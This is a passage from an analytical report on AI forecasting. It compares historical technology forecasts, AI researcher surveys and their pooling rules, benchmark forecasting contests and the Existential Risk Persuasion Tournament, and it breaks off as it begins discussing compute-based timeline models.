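The other rows also depend on a few documents. NASA's *Outlook for Space* supplied 19 of the 38 hits for quantitative trends, from only 28 forecasts. The other two main documents in that group had 19 hits from 50 forecasts, or 38%, the same rate as models. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Some of its predictions described things that already existed. For example, it predicted a light rocket weapon that a soldier could carry, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

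The experts' earlier advantage also did not reappear. In the sample that Mullins used for statistical tests, the predicted event occurred for about a third of expert forecasts and two-thirds of quantitative trend forecasts. The later results don't support the division of labour that the 2013 results suggest, in which planners ask experts whether something will happen and use a trend line to predict when. However, a single old study is weak evidence against it.

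Long-range technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time in the 2018 study but only 14% in the earlier one, even though both used the 30% rule. The choice of documents evidently makes a large difference. The rule also allows larger errors for longer forecasts, with a margin of 3 years for a 10-year forecast and 9 years for a 30-year forecast.

Kott and Perconti found much higher accuracy using an easier test. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, and the forecasts scored 0.76 out of 1 on average. A forecast counted as correct if the technology had appeared anywhere in the world by 2020, however early, and partly correct forecasts earned partial credit.

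The researchers compared forecasts by subject, not by method, so their results can't show whether combining methods helped. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication scored 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. An earlier study they cite found a similar gap and suggested that steady improvements in computing had made the first group easier to forecast. That is mildly encouraging for forecasting AI from trend lines. But the researchers did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, and unexpected advances are among the things AI forecasters most need to catch.

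### Why the scores settle so little

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and was disappointed by it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he argues that old forecasts are often too vague to score and rarely come with probabilities. One 1964 forecast in the study's files was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. To score this forecast of an AI milestone, someone would have to decide what a high-IQ machine is, including whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would qualify.

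Muehlhauser also finds the studies' comparisons with random guessing unconvincing. Mullins put the success rate of a random guess at 21% and concluded that every method generally did better. However, the statistical test could only show whether a method was worse than guessing. The experts' success rate in that test was 17%, and the lack of proof that they did worse than chance doesn't show that they did better.

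The larger difficulty in judging whether to combine the methods is that they were used to forecast different things. The UN used trends to forecast urban and rural populations, which change slowly, while many of the RAND experts' forecasts were about inventions. A trend line might have done no better on the inventions than the experts did. PollyVote could compare its methods fairly because all of them predicted the same vote, and a fair test for technology would likewise need several methods to forecast the dates of the same events.

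Mullins cites more direct evidence from an older study by Carbone and colleagues, in which experts reviewed and changed quantitative forecasts and made them less accurate. People who adjust 20-year technology forecasts get none of the practice that hurricane forecasters get.

### Predicting what AI researchers will study

Bibliometric methods can be very accurate when they are used to predict research itself. Krenn and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, treated AI research as a network of concepts, linking two concepts if papers had discussed them together. The task was to predict which unlinked concepts would become linked. Several of the methods came from a 2021 competition, and the best ones combined hand-designed features with machine learning. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the work in 2023.

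The best methods achieved an AUC above 0.99 for strong new links, which formed at least three times. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair that became linked above a randomly chosen pair that didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) extends the approach to topics that attract many citations. A neural network trained on data from 2016 achieved an AUC of 0.948 on data from 2019.

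A method can rank pairs well enough to score an AUC of 0.99 and still be wrong about most of the links it predicts, if few pairs link. For example, it might flag 83% of the pairs that will link and 1% of those that won't. If only one pair in a thousand links, more than 90% of the flagged pairs will be false alarms.

Even a perfect list would not show when an AI milestone will be reached. A system could correctly predict a surge of papers connecting language models with olympiad mathematics without predicting the date of a gold medal. Earlier papers are a good guide to later ones because researchers choose topics partly by following recent successes and available funding. The date of the medal depends on whether the methods work and how much computing power a company applies to them. Some problems attract papers for decades because nobody can solve them, and a small team can solve a problem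 that few people were writing about. Papers may also surge after a breakthrough, too late to help predict it.

In 2019, Ross Gruetzemacher, who studies AI forecasting, proposed a framework for combining such evidence with other kinds. It uses expert judgement, statistical forecasts and scenarios to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change society. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) describes the framework as an attempt to make predictions more reliable by combining many techniques. The framework centres on a map of the technologies that might lead to transformative AI, which experts use to turn the various forecasts into probabilities over time.

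This is a more structured form of triangulation than usual, because experts must show on the map which developments they think depend on which others. But Gruetzemacher outlined a process rather than a set of dated forecasts, so there are no predictions to score for accuracy. If the tests of the AIA Forecaster are a guide, experts could improve the forecasts on the map by adding information the forecasts leave out, but may add little by merely reweighing them.

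None of the studies here tests a forecast that used publication or patent counts to predict when an AI milestone would be reached. Good results on research topics, and fair results for numerical trends in general, are indirect evidence at best. Anyone who gives weight to publication counts in an AI forecast therefore does so without knowing how large the errors in such forecasts usually are.

### When AI writes the papers

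The counts have also become harder to interpret. Much AI research appears first on arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers posted before formal peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of new submission limits, gives the number of papers arXiv received in three Septembers.

| Month | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
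|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | – |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

At the earlier growth rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. Its AI category grew much faster than the total. Avasthi (2026), a scientist who criticises the new limits, reports that it grew more than sixfold in two years. An analyst who fitted a curve to these figures without knowing what caused the growth might conclude that AI would reach all its milestones several times sooner.

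Some of the growth probably reflects faster research. Boboris says AI tools make parts of research faster and easier, and Avasthi argues that a scientist using them can go from a question to a result in days instead of months. But Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, reports that AI is "turbocharging low-quality output". Whichever effect is larger, an average paper no longer represents the same amount of human work as it did in 2024. This is a structural break, so any earlier relationship between paper counts and progress may no longer hold.

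On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count towards the limit. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools and improves its moderation. The limit creates a second break in the submission series within two years, this time for administrative reasons. If submissions now level off, their growth curve will look like that of a maturing field, although the cap may be the cause.

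Leading AI laboratories also keep much of their work unpublished, which makes AI look less advanced than it is in publication counts, while large numbers of minor papers make it look more advanced. The two biases might partly cancel, but outsiders can't measure the effect of unpublished work, so they can't tell which bias is larger or correct for either. Patents are little help with recent work because applications normally stay secret for 18 months.

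## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

People who build AI systems know things that publication counts don't capture, including results their employers keep private. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, most recently for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts asks when AI will be able to do various things and pools the answers into one probability for each year. This is within-method combination on a very large scale, and the choice of pooling rule can change the headline date by decades.

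The surveys have two main milestones. The first is when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. The second, full automation of labour, is when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both milestones concern what will be feasible, not what employers will adopt. The table shows the year by which the pooled forecast gives each milestone a 50% chance.

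| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) explains that the 2023 survey was larger because it covered six publication venues instead of two. Researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest, so adding them probably doesn't explain the 13-year drop in the first date. The surveys took place in the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between.

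The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, again researchers who had published at top venues. They answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026 under a title that ends "sooner than we thought".

### From three numbers to a curve

Every respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. Half estimate how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half estimate how likely the milestone is within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). In 2023, AI Impacts asked each person about only four of 39 narrower tasks to keep the survey short, so each task received about 250 estimates.

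*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports two sets of median answers on machines doing every task. An imaginary respondent who gave the first set would expect a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. One who gave the second would expect a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

AI Impacts first fits a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve set by two numbers called shape and scale, to each person's answers. A shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years fit the first respondent's answers well, giving a 10% chance within 4.9 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 53. No gamma curve matches all three of the second respondent's answers exactly, but one comes within about three percentage points of each and reaches 50% after 39 years.

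The second step is to average the curves' probabilities in each year, which is the linear pool from the first section. After 27 years the first curve is at 64% and the second at 36%, so the pooled forecast is 50%. That is a little earlier than the midpoint of the two respondents' own 50% dates. With 1,714 real respondents, the same procedure gave 24 years, or 2047.

Averaging the years instead would have produced a useless estimate, because some respondents entered enormous numbers. When people in the fixed-probabilities framing were asked how many years it would take for full automation to have a 50% chance, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years.

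### Other defensible rules

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data, combining the answers about tasks with those about occupations, taking the median probability in each year instead of the mean, and replacing the gamma distribution with a flexible curve that passes through all three of a person's answers.

| What is pooled | Rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
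| Every task | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's recalculation for occupations gives 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.) The new headline date is 26 years later than 2047, although the survey responses are the same. The 80% date hardly moves, because taking the median also narrows the distribution. In every case that Adamczewski compared, the median was below the mean at first and later rose above it.

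Of the three choices, the curve fitting matters least. Some individual fits are bad. For example, one person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the gamma curve turned this into 99.98%. But such errors have little effect on the pooled result. The other two choices have large effects. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the two questions is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

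The geometric mean of odds doesn't work on these data because, in almost any year, some fitted curves are so close to 0 or 100% that they force the pooled answer to the same extreme. Adamczewski found that capping forecasts at 10% and 90% before taking the geometric mean gives roughly the same result as the mean AI Impacts uses. This is odd because AI Impacts asks half its respondents when they would assign exactly those probabilities.

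The pooled date also shows little about how much researchers agree. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%, so a forecast of around 50% matches hardly anyone's view. Surveying more people doesn't solve this. The 2023 forecast has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one, even though respondents' views did not converge. Grace and colleagues point out that the interval measures how well they know the average respondent's view.

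### One future, several dates

Grace and colleagues report enough results from 2023 to compare five ways of estimating a date for human-level AI from the same pool of researchers. Changing the wording of the question shifts the date about as much as changing the rule for combining the answers.

| Way of asking | Years until the milestone |
|---|---|
| Every task, fixed probabilities | 17 |
| Every task, fixed years | 34 |
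| Every task, both framings pooled | 24 |
| Extrapolating from progress so far in the respondent's own area | 19 |
| Every occupation, both framings pooled | 93 |

For the fourth row, researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it, and AI Impacts extended that rate, so the result combines a survey with trend extrapolation. The extrapolation assumes a constant rate, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said it had been slower. Allowing for this acceleration would probably give an even earlier date.

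The fixed-years framing has produced later dates in all three surveys. For retail salesperson, the median answer in that framing was a 50% chance by 2043, which is later than about 85% of the answers in the other framing. Perhaps people take the numbers in a question as a hint about what a sensible answer is. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, say they don't know which framing is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

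Averaging the forecasts from two wordings of the same question seems reasonable. Respondents see one wording at random, and if the wordings bias answers in opposite directions, averaging removes some of the distortion. For averaging to help, though, the actual date must fall between the two forecasts, and both could be too late.

The gap between tasks and occupations is harder to justify, because the two dates are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better than people, they can also do every occupation. The occupations milestone should therefore be at least as likely as the tasks milestone by any given year. Yet the pooled answers give tasks a 50% chance by 2047 and occupations only a 20% chance by 2051. As *AI Impacts Survey* notes, "every task" is also a very demanding standard, since it covers physical as well as intellectual work.

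Adamczewski argues for combining the two mainly because of how people use the results. The earlier date has received far more publicity, and a single figure makes it harder to choose whichever date suits an argument. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, from AI Impacts, had already acknowledged that its headline date "biasedly" left out the answers on full automation.

Using the combined date as a forecast, however, means betting that the truth lies in the middle. If machines can do everything by 2040, the tasks date will have missed by 7 years and the combined date of 2073 by 33. If it takes until 2080, these errors are reversed. Averaging hides the contradiction without correcting its cause, which can't be random error because hundreds of people answered each question and the gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys.

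Grace and colleagues list possible reasons why the questions about tasks and occupations got different answers. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations comes after several about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have led respondents to think of obstacles. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to. AI Impacts could test these explanations by changing one feature at a time, which would improve the forecast more than a better pooling rule would.

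### How the milestones turned out

Nobody can score the headline dates yet, but AI has since achieved some of the narrower tasks. No one officially decides when a task has been achieved, so the years given below involve some judgement.

| Task | Survey | 50% chance by | Achieved | Years too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | 2019 | 1 |
| Write simple Python programs from a description | 2016 | 2024 | 2021 | 3 |
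| Write a high-school history essay that earns a good grade | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | 3 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 | 25 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2023 | 2045 | 2026 | 19 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | 24 |

The poker program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player games in 2019, and OpenAI's Codex was writing short Python programs in 2021. GPT-4 earned the top grade on a US history exam for high-school students in 2023. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam problems. Todd (2026) gives the last two dates in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize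 problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the Millennium Prize proof is computer-checked.

All six forecasts were too late. The 2022 list would probably score about the same, since its forecasts for the 32 tasks it shares with the 2023 list were on average only a year later.

The count is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because a table of achieved tasks can include a task forecast for 2045 only if AI achieved it early. The forecasts that were too optimistic are among the tasks that AI had not achieved by the predicted date. In 2016, researchers expected programs to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2019, and robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by 2022, but neither happened on time.

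The short-range forecasts were off by a few years in both directions, while the long-range forecasts for mathematics were off by about two decades. About 250 people answered on each task in 2023, so chance differences between respondents can explain very little of an error that large. Most of it was an error they shared. Even the 2024 respondents expected a famous mathematics problem to be solved in about 2054.

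*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the separate concern that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. That would make the predicted dates too early, but in the large misses so far, the predicted dates were too late. Still, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did, so a change in the mix of respondents could by itself move the headline date.

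### Busy respondents and vague questions

Defenders of the surveys can fairly say that critics expect too much of busy people who are answering a short questionnaire and whose expertise is in AI research, not forecasting. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge this lack of forecasting expertise and present the answers as one piece of evidence among several. They write in their preprint that there are no established methods for judging the future of AI well, so forecasters must combine noisy ones, such as trends, historical comparisons, markets and expert judgement.

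Low participation is a common objection to these surveys. Contributors to *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion, disagree about how much the 2023 survey's 15% response rate matters. Grace and colleagues checked for bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but people who answered may still hold different opinions from people who didn't.

Wording also affects answers about some subjects less than answers about dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 four versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly bad outcome got similar answers, with medians of 5% on three and 10% on the fourth.

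The vagueness of the tasks affects how the record should be read. AI Impacts kept the 2016 tasks on its later lists whether or not AI had already achieved them, and in 2023 the pooled forecasts still put poker and simple Python programs in the future. Respondents may have set a higher bar than the table above does, or may not have known what existing systems could do. Either way, a task that researchers always place a few years ahead will get a later date in every survey. This may partly explain why the later surveys put 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016 further into the future.

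The pooled dates mostly moved in the right direction between 2022 and 2023, which offers some support for pooling them. Both headline dates came forward, as did the forecasts for 21 of the 32 shared tasks. The changes from 2016 to 2022 offer much less support. Although that period included AlphaStar, GPT-3 and AlphaFold, the date by which machines could do every task came forward by only one year, and the date for full automation moved back by 28 years.

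The surveys therefore reflected the acceleration mostly after ChatGPT had made it obvious. Anyone who combines them with other methods also has to allow for the age of the answers. Those from December 2024 were published in 2026, and the headline forecast date had once moved by 13 years in little more than a year.

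## Forecasting contests on AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

Nobody officially decides when AI has achieved one of the tasks in the AI Impacts surveys, and many of the predicted dates are decades away. Forecasting contests avoid both problems because participants predict a benchmark score on a fixed date and are paid for accuracy. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned one in August 2021 through Hypermind, a platform where forecasters compete for prize money. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 (*AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt, 2023).

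Two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, attracted most of the attention. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Of the other two, one tested whether a model could interpret short videos, and the other tested whether it could still recognise pictures altered to fool it. The table gives the crowd's pooled forecasts for the first year.

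| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the crowd's 90% intervals, the ranges it considered 90% likely to contain the result. The best MATH score when the contest began was 6.9%, and the crowd expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had been surprised by how high even these forecasts were. Google's Minerva, a language model trained further on mathematical and scientific text, scored 50.3% in 2022.

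Google published the Minerva result on the day the first forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the crowd's forecast would have appeared much more accurate, which is a weakness of scoring forecasts on fixed dates. The forecast would still have been years too late, though, because the crowd had not expected a score like this until 2025.

Hypermind's forecasts may also have suffered because the prize money came to only about $20 per person per question, its software limited how wide some forecasts could be, and its forecasters were more used to geopolitics. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI, whose software did not limit the width of forecasts. Samotsvety still gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026. Averaging its forecast with Hypermind's would not have helped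 much, because both groups expected far slower progress than occurred.

A trend line would not have helped much in 2021 either, because few people had yet tried to build a model that did well on MATH. The history of other benchmarks might have helped more. On a language test called LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters who looked at such cases might not have predicted 50% on MATH, but they would have had good reason to make their ranges much wider.

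### The second round

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and forecasters on Metaculus answered the same questions. His MATH forecast clearly illustrates triangulation because he wrote down each step. He first calculated that the recent pace of improvement would take the score to 85.1%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an initial jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. He then listed improvements that researchers were likely to make, such as training on more mathematical text, which also suggested about 71%. He allowed a 12% chance that nobody would publish a significant advance, raised the forecast a little because he had been too low before, and moved it towards the Metaculus median of 74%.

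Steinhardt's resulting forecast for MATH had a median of 73%, with an 80% chance of a score between 55% and 90%. For MMLU, his median was 82%, with a 50% chance of a score between 77% and 89%. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, within his ranges. Steinhardt judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU score was again far outside their range, even though they could revise their forecasts for a month after he published his reasoning.

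These forecasts allow a small test of combining forecasting methods. The table averages Hypermind's July medians with a straight trend line at Steinhardt's estimated pace, which was 1.2 points a month for MMLU.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | Miss | MMLU | Miss | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | 5.5 | 72.5% | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| Straight trend line | 85.1% | 15.5 | 81.9% | 4.5 | 10.0 |
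| Average of the two | 74.6% | 5.0 | 77.2% | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| Steinhardt's judgement | 73% | 3.4 | 82% | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Averaging the crowd forecast with the trend line reduced the typical error by more than a quarter. All of the gain came from MATH, where one forecast was too high and the other too low. On MMLU both were too low, so the average did no better than picking one at random and much worse than the trend line. Steinhardt's judgement was more accurate than the average on both questions. He had a good reason to discount the MATH trend, but two questions are too few to tell skill from luck.

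The trend line also involves judgement, such as when to start counting progress. The MMLU line above adds 12 months of progress to a best score of 67.5%. But DeepMind published that score in March 2022, and adding the 15 months of progress since then would give 85.5%, less than a point from the result.

### Which forecasters to trust

Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters in a separate tournament, with Hypermind last. This reversed his impression from the year before, based largely on informal conversations, that AI researchers had underestimated progress even more than Hypermind had. In the second round, the experts gave numerical forecasts and had a small financial incentive to be right. Experts who take part in such contests may also be better forecasters than their colleagues.

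*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses these results to argue that organisers should track how accurate each type of forecaster is on near-term questions and weight their longer-range forecasts accordingly. It says machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the first year's evidence about them was mostly anecdotal, so the apparent improvement may come from a change in how they were asked. Tracking accuracy is sensible, but weights from these two rounds would be based on a few scores, most of which depended on the same advances in language models.

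Some relevant information was also not public. A participant in both Hypermind's contest and the separate tournament later wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score, many months before the public did. People who know such results often must keep them secret, so a crowd of outsiders can all be wrong about something that a few insiders have already measured.

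The contest's original forecasts for 2025 were far too low. In 2021, the crowd forecast a score of 52% on the full MATH benchmark, but by 2025 a model had scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a subset of it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a separate and much larger tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and domain experts, answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. The organisers wanted to know whether discussion would change minds and whether accuracy on short-term questions correlated with particular views of long-term risk.

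By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

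Combining forecasts made a larger difference than the choice of group. The median of the participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts. If participants' accuracy followed a bell curve, the median would have beaten about 84% of them. About 27 people would have been more accurate than the median, but the organisers had no sure way of identifying them in 2022. The gain is good evidence for combining forecasts made with the same method, particularly since a median, unlike a plain average, is not mathematically guaranteed to do at least as well as the typical forecast in it.

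The median forecast still did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that it beat an even simpler algorithm that assumed no change. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm.

### Why the trend line did so well

The institute explains that many of the 38 questions concerned either unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On a question about a rare disaster within two years, an algorithm that predicts no disaster will usually get a near-perfect score. People who allow a 3% or 5% chance may be better prepared for the disaster, but they score slightly worse each time it doesn't happen. For slow-moving quantities, the latest figures already largely indicate the answer, and a forecaster needs a good reason to depart from the trend.

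A method's overall score can differ greatly from its score on AI questions. Suppose a trend line beats the crowd by 0.3 standard deviations on 34 questions about slow or uneventful subjects, but loses by 2 on four questions about AI benchmarks. It would still be ahead by about 0.06 standard deviations across all 38. Someone who used the overall score to choose a method for forecasting AI would then choose the less accurate one.

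Steinhardt's figures suggest how well a trend line would have done on AI benchmarks alone. By his calculation, the best MATH score rose by about 2.9 points a month between March 2021 and June 2022. A straight line at that pace would have passed 100% by the end of 2023, so a forecaster could not have used it to answer the tournament's question about 2024. The forecaster would have needed a curve that levelled off, and would have had to guess where. Assuming no change would have been much worse. It would have left MATH at about 50% and MMLU at 67.5%, and GPT-4 alone raised the MMLU score to 86.4% within a year.

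Forecasters could not extrapolate from earlier gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad because no AI system had won one. They could have extrapolated from scores on easier problems, but would have had to decide which score corresponded to a gold medal.

### What the two groups expected of AI

Superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall, but their accuracy differed on AI questions. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on each of the four AI benchmarks the institute discusses. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text.

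| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 16.1% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 31.8% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 17.2% |

If these figures are the chances of a result at least as good as the one that occurred, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would have an average as low as the superforecasters' about once in a thousand tries, and one as low as the experts' about once in 25. But the questions were not independent, because general improvements in language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together. A single surprise could therefore account for most of the error.

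The superforecasters did poorly partly because they had missed Google's Minerva. Steinhardt notes that in the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering. Some may have run out of time, and the experts may have done better because they had heard about Minerva's result. The superforecasters then raised their forecasts substantially. One participant cited the first results of Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress again.

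Such exchanges spread useful information, but they also make forecasts less independent. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares several of the tournament's forecasts with the assumptions of a compute-based model. One forecast was of how much AI developers would spend on the largest training run. The experts' initial forecasts were well above the superforecasters'. After discussion, the experts lowered theirs, and the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. Averaging the two groups' forecasts afterwards would have combined numbers that discussion had already partly averaged.

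### Pooling the Olympiad forecasts

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. A planner at the time might reasonably have combined the two groups' forecasts, since both groups had good credentials and neither had a long record on AI. The table shows scores for the main ways of combining them. The logarithmic penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Lower is better on both measures.

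| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| Plain average | 5.5% | 0.894 | 2.91 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.5% | 0.912 | 3.10 |
| Geometric mean, odds raised to the power 1.5 | 1.0% | 0.980 | 4.59 |

The geometric mean of the two groups' odds, 0.0235 and 0.0941, is 0.0471, or a probability of 4.5%. Both pools did worse than the experts alone, and so would any other weighted average that gave the superforecasters a positive weight. Pushing the pooled probability away from 50% lowered it to 1.0%, worse than either group's forecast.

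The usual argument for extremising was weak here because the two groups' evidence overlapped. The superforecasters and experts had read each other's arguments for months, and both may have been sceptical for much the same reason, that existing models did poorly at mathematics. Extremising counted the shared evidence twice, which made the pooled forecast too confident.

But a single event isn't enough to show that pooling was a bad choice. A yes/no question resolves to either 0% or 100%, so both forecasts err in the same direction, and their average always does worse than the better one. If no AI system had won gold by the end of 2025, the superforecasters would have beaten the pool instead. One gold medal is also weak evidence about which probability was right in 2022. Under the Brier score, the experts' forecast was the better choice in advance only if the true chance was above 7.0%, halfway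 between 5.5% and 8.6%.

Pooling helps when different forecasters are right on different questions. On each of the four AI outcomes, the experts gave a higher probability than the superforecasters, and even the experts' forecast was too low. Including the superforecasters therefore made the pooled forecast less accurate than the experts' own on all four questions.

### Too slow on AI, too fast on hydrogen

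Both groups in the same tournament were much too optimistic about green technology, which is good evidence against simply expecting faster technological progress. The institute reports two examples from 2024.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

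The experts were further from the truth on both climate questions. They had expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. A planner who relied only on experts because of the AI results would have missed the hydrogen cost by $4.00, compared with $3.00 for the superforecasters and $3.50 for an equal-weight average. The average would have been the second-best choice in both fields, which is reasonable if nobody knows which group will do better on the next subject.

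The results do not rule out a correction applied only to AI forecasts. Steinhardt made one in 2022, when he raised his forecasts because they had been too low in one earlier round. His MMLU forecast was still too low, but his MATH forecast was slightly too high. The size of the right correction also depends on the benchmark. In the first round, the crowd badly underestimated scores in mathematics, but scores on altered pictures were below the forecast.

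Older evidence does not show that forecasters consistently underestimate AI progress either. An analysis of Metaculus forecasts, published by Open Philanthropy, cites a July 2021 check of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had overestimated progress. A forecaster who corrected for this would have lowered their forecasts just before Minerva and GPT-4. More recently, forecasts have again been too low. Todd found in October 2026 that both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, with superforecasters furthest off.

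The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Giving accurate participants more weight would therefore change the group's average view of those risks very little, and would not settle the longer-range disagreements either.

One of the next questions, which resolve in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, so a plain average gives 5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.1%. The gap is similar to the one for the Olympiad, and a planner who pools the two forecasts is again relying on the superforecasters to know something that the experts don't.

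## Compute-based models of AI timelines, and mixing them with judgement

The forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also estimated how much companies would spend on training AI and how fast algorithms would improve. Compute-based models turn estimates like these into dates. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, which forecasts transformative AI, itself combines several forecasts, using weights that Cotra chose by judgement.

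### Biological anchors, step by step

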